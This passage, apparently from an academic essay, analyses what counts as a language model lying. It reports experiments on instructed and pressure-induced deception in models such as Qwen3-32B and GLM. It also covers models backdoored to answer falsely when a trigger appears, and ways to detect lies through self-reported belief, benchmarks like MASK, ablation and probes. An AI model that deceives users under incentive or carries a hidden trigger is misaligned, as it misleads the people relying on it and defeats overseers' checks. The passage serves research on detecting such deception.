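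The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. When instructed to give false answers, the models gave their deceptive answers low average ratings for belief, between 0.050 and 0.115, but higher ones for commitment, between 0.212 and 0.521. Telling Qwen to report the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment on one set of scenarios from 0.438 to 0.850, while its reported belief fell from 0.073 to 0.054.

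The pattern also appeared when the scenario put pressure on the models but nobody asked them for a falsehood. Deceptive answers from Qwen and GLM had higher commitment than belief on average, and their other answers had lower commitment than belief. Asad and colleagues then showed each model its answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions. For Qwen and GLM, average belief was between 0.16 and 0.56 for deceptive answers and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the rest.

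If we treat these reports as credences, which is an extrapolation, nearly all the instructed falsehoods are close to 0.1, the line for a lie at a belief threshold of 0.9. The uninstructed ones are harder to classify. An answer that a model rates at 0.56 falls short of belief at that threshold, and it isn't a lie by Marsili's condition. We can't tell from the averages how many individual answers were at 0.1 or below, so some of what the judging model classified as deception may have been assertion without belief.

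The study's "commitment" ratings measure how defensible a model considers its answer. This differs from the dualist's commitment, which involves relying on a claim in one's own reasoning. A barrister, for example, may be able to defend a claim firmly without relying on it in that way. The gap between the ratings therefore doesn't show that the model has an attitude of belief separate from its credence. It is closer to a measure of potential overclaiming. Readers choosing between two deceptive answers to the same prompt said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78 per cent of comparisons.

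Low reported belief was also useful for detecting deception. When answers to the same instruction were compared, and the instruction didn't ask for falsehoods, deceptive answers received lower reported belief than honest ones 86 to 88 per cent of the time for Qwen and 72 to 83 per cent for GLM. But this method failed for some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Average reported belief in the false answers was 0.844 for a version of Gemma and 0.866 for a version of Qwen. Asad and colleagues say these models behave as though they believe what they were trained to say. That is possible, but after the trigger the models might also answer the question about belief falsely. Asking that question in a conversation without the trigger would help to decide between these explanations.

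### One denial and several verdicts

Suppose that when a user asks neutrally, a model has a credence of 0.92 that a bridge opened in 1932. A town that has already printed posters giving the year as 1931 then employs the model as a spokesman. The town's instructions contain no evidence about the bridge. When a visitor asks, the model says, "The bridge did not open in 1932."

On a threshold view, whether the denial was dishonest depends on the model's credence in 1932 when it made the denial, which the neutral question didn't measure. The table compares three possibilities. For Krauss's requirement, it assumes that the denial lowers the visitor's credence in 1932 from 0.5 to 0.05.

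| Test | Credence still 0.92 | Credence down to 0.7 | Credence down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.6 | Lie | Lie | Sincere |
| Threshold of 0.9 | Lie | Unbelieved | Sincere |
| More likely false than true | Lie | Milder lie | Not a lie |
| Expected damage to the hearer | Present | Present | Absent |
| Denial compared with neutral answers | Lie | Lie | Lie |

With a threshold of 0.9, the denial stops being a lie when the model's credence in what it denies falls from 0.92 to 0.88. A little pressure on the model's confidence would then excuse the denial, even though the model still considers it very likely to be false. Marsili's condition handles this better, because the denial only becomes a milder lie as the credence falls towards one half.

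The last row shows the verdict under MASK if the neutral answers pass the consistency check. It is the same in every column because MASK never measures what the model believes under pressure. Its designers excluded prompts that claim new evidence because they know that a prompt can change a belief. But a model can also lose confidence without evidence, as the experiments with "Are you sure?" found. Wang and colleagues would likewise call the denial a lie in all three columns if the model generally believes that the bridge opened in 1932. But they add that a model may have different beliefs in different contexts, so contradicting itself isn't proof of a lie. Huan and colleagues also consider the actual date, so if the bridge opened in 1931, they would count the denial as the truth whatever the model believed.

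On the stability theory, the neutral credence of 0.92 may not have been a belief. If the only possibilities are "1932" and "not 1932", it was a belief, since 0.92 is more than 0.08. But suppose the visitor had asked for the month, and the model considers the twelve months of 1932 equally likely. Each month then has a probability of about 0.077, which is less than the 0.08 for all other years together. The credence in 1932 is now too unstable to count as a belief, so even if it stays at 0.92, the denial contradicts no belief and isn't a lie. That is hard to accept, because the model would be misleading the visitor just as badly, and it is a reason to treat the year and the month as separate questions when judging honesty.

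A dualist would decide the case by whether the model took 1932 as settled, rather than by its credence. If it still took the date as settled while speaking to the visitor, it lied. If it had only ever regarded 1932 as very likely, it denied something it didn't outright believe. Its credence could be 0.92 in both cases, so a dualist needs evidence about how the model uses the date.

### A lie or a change of mind?

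To tell whether the model lied, an experimenter could remove its reason for lying within the same conversation. After the denial, a message might explain that the posters have been reprinted and ask for the date again. The model should go back to 1932 if it had been lying, and still deny that date if it had changed its mind. MASK tested GPT-4o in a similar way, by asking it outside its role whether its previous statement was true. GPT-4o's replies agreed with MASK's verdict of honesty or lying in 83.6 per cent of cases. Such answers aren't conclusive, because the question itself may prompt a model to reconsider, and a lying model can repeat the lie.

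A better test is to give the model a second use for the date while the pressure continues. Suppose it has to tell the visitor when the bridge opened and, in the same conversation, calculate the bridge's age for a safety inspector. If it tells the visitor 1931 but calculates from 1932, it still relies on 1932, and its answer to the visitor would count as a lie on both the threshold and dualist views. If it uses 1931 for both, it has probably changed its mind, unless it expects the visitor to see the calculation and is keeping its answers consistent.

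Experimenters can also vary the evidence and the incentive independently. One version of the prompt would include a document that gives the date as 1931, but no posters and no reason to please anyone. Another would increase the town's interest in 1931 without adding evidence. If the model denies 1932 only when the prompt gives it an incentive to, and its credence barely changes on neutral measures, lying is the natural explanation. If the document alone produces the denial, the model has changed its belief, rightly or wrongly.

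Evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable because it doesn't rely on what the model reports. Huan and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to lie, switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of lying to its ordinary error rate. The right answers were evidently still available to the model while it was lying. But they might also remain available to a model whose belief had changed for one conversation, so this result doesn't show what the model believed when it made the statement. A probe could estimate that directly if it worked reliably in new situations. However, Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of lie did poorly on others, and that asking the model whether its statement was true worked better.

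Any of these measurements has to be taken just before the model makes the assertion, because writing a denial may itself lower the model's credence in what it denied. Its credence in 1932 could be 0.92 just before it writes "The bridge did not open in 1932" and 0.3 two sentences later. An experimenter who measured it only at the end would wrongly conclude that it had fallen before the model wrote the denial. If the threshold is 0.6, the first denial was a lie, but the same sentence repeated at the end of the answer would be sincere.
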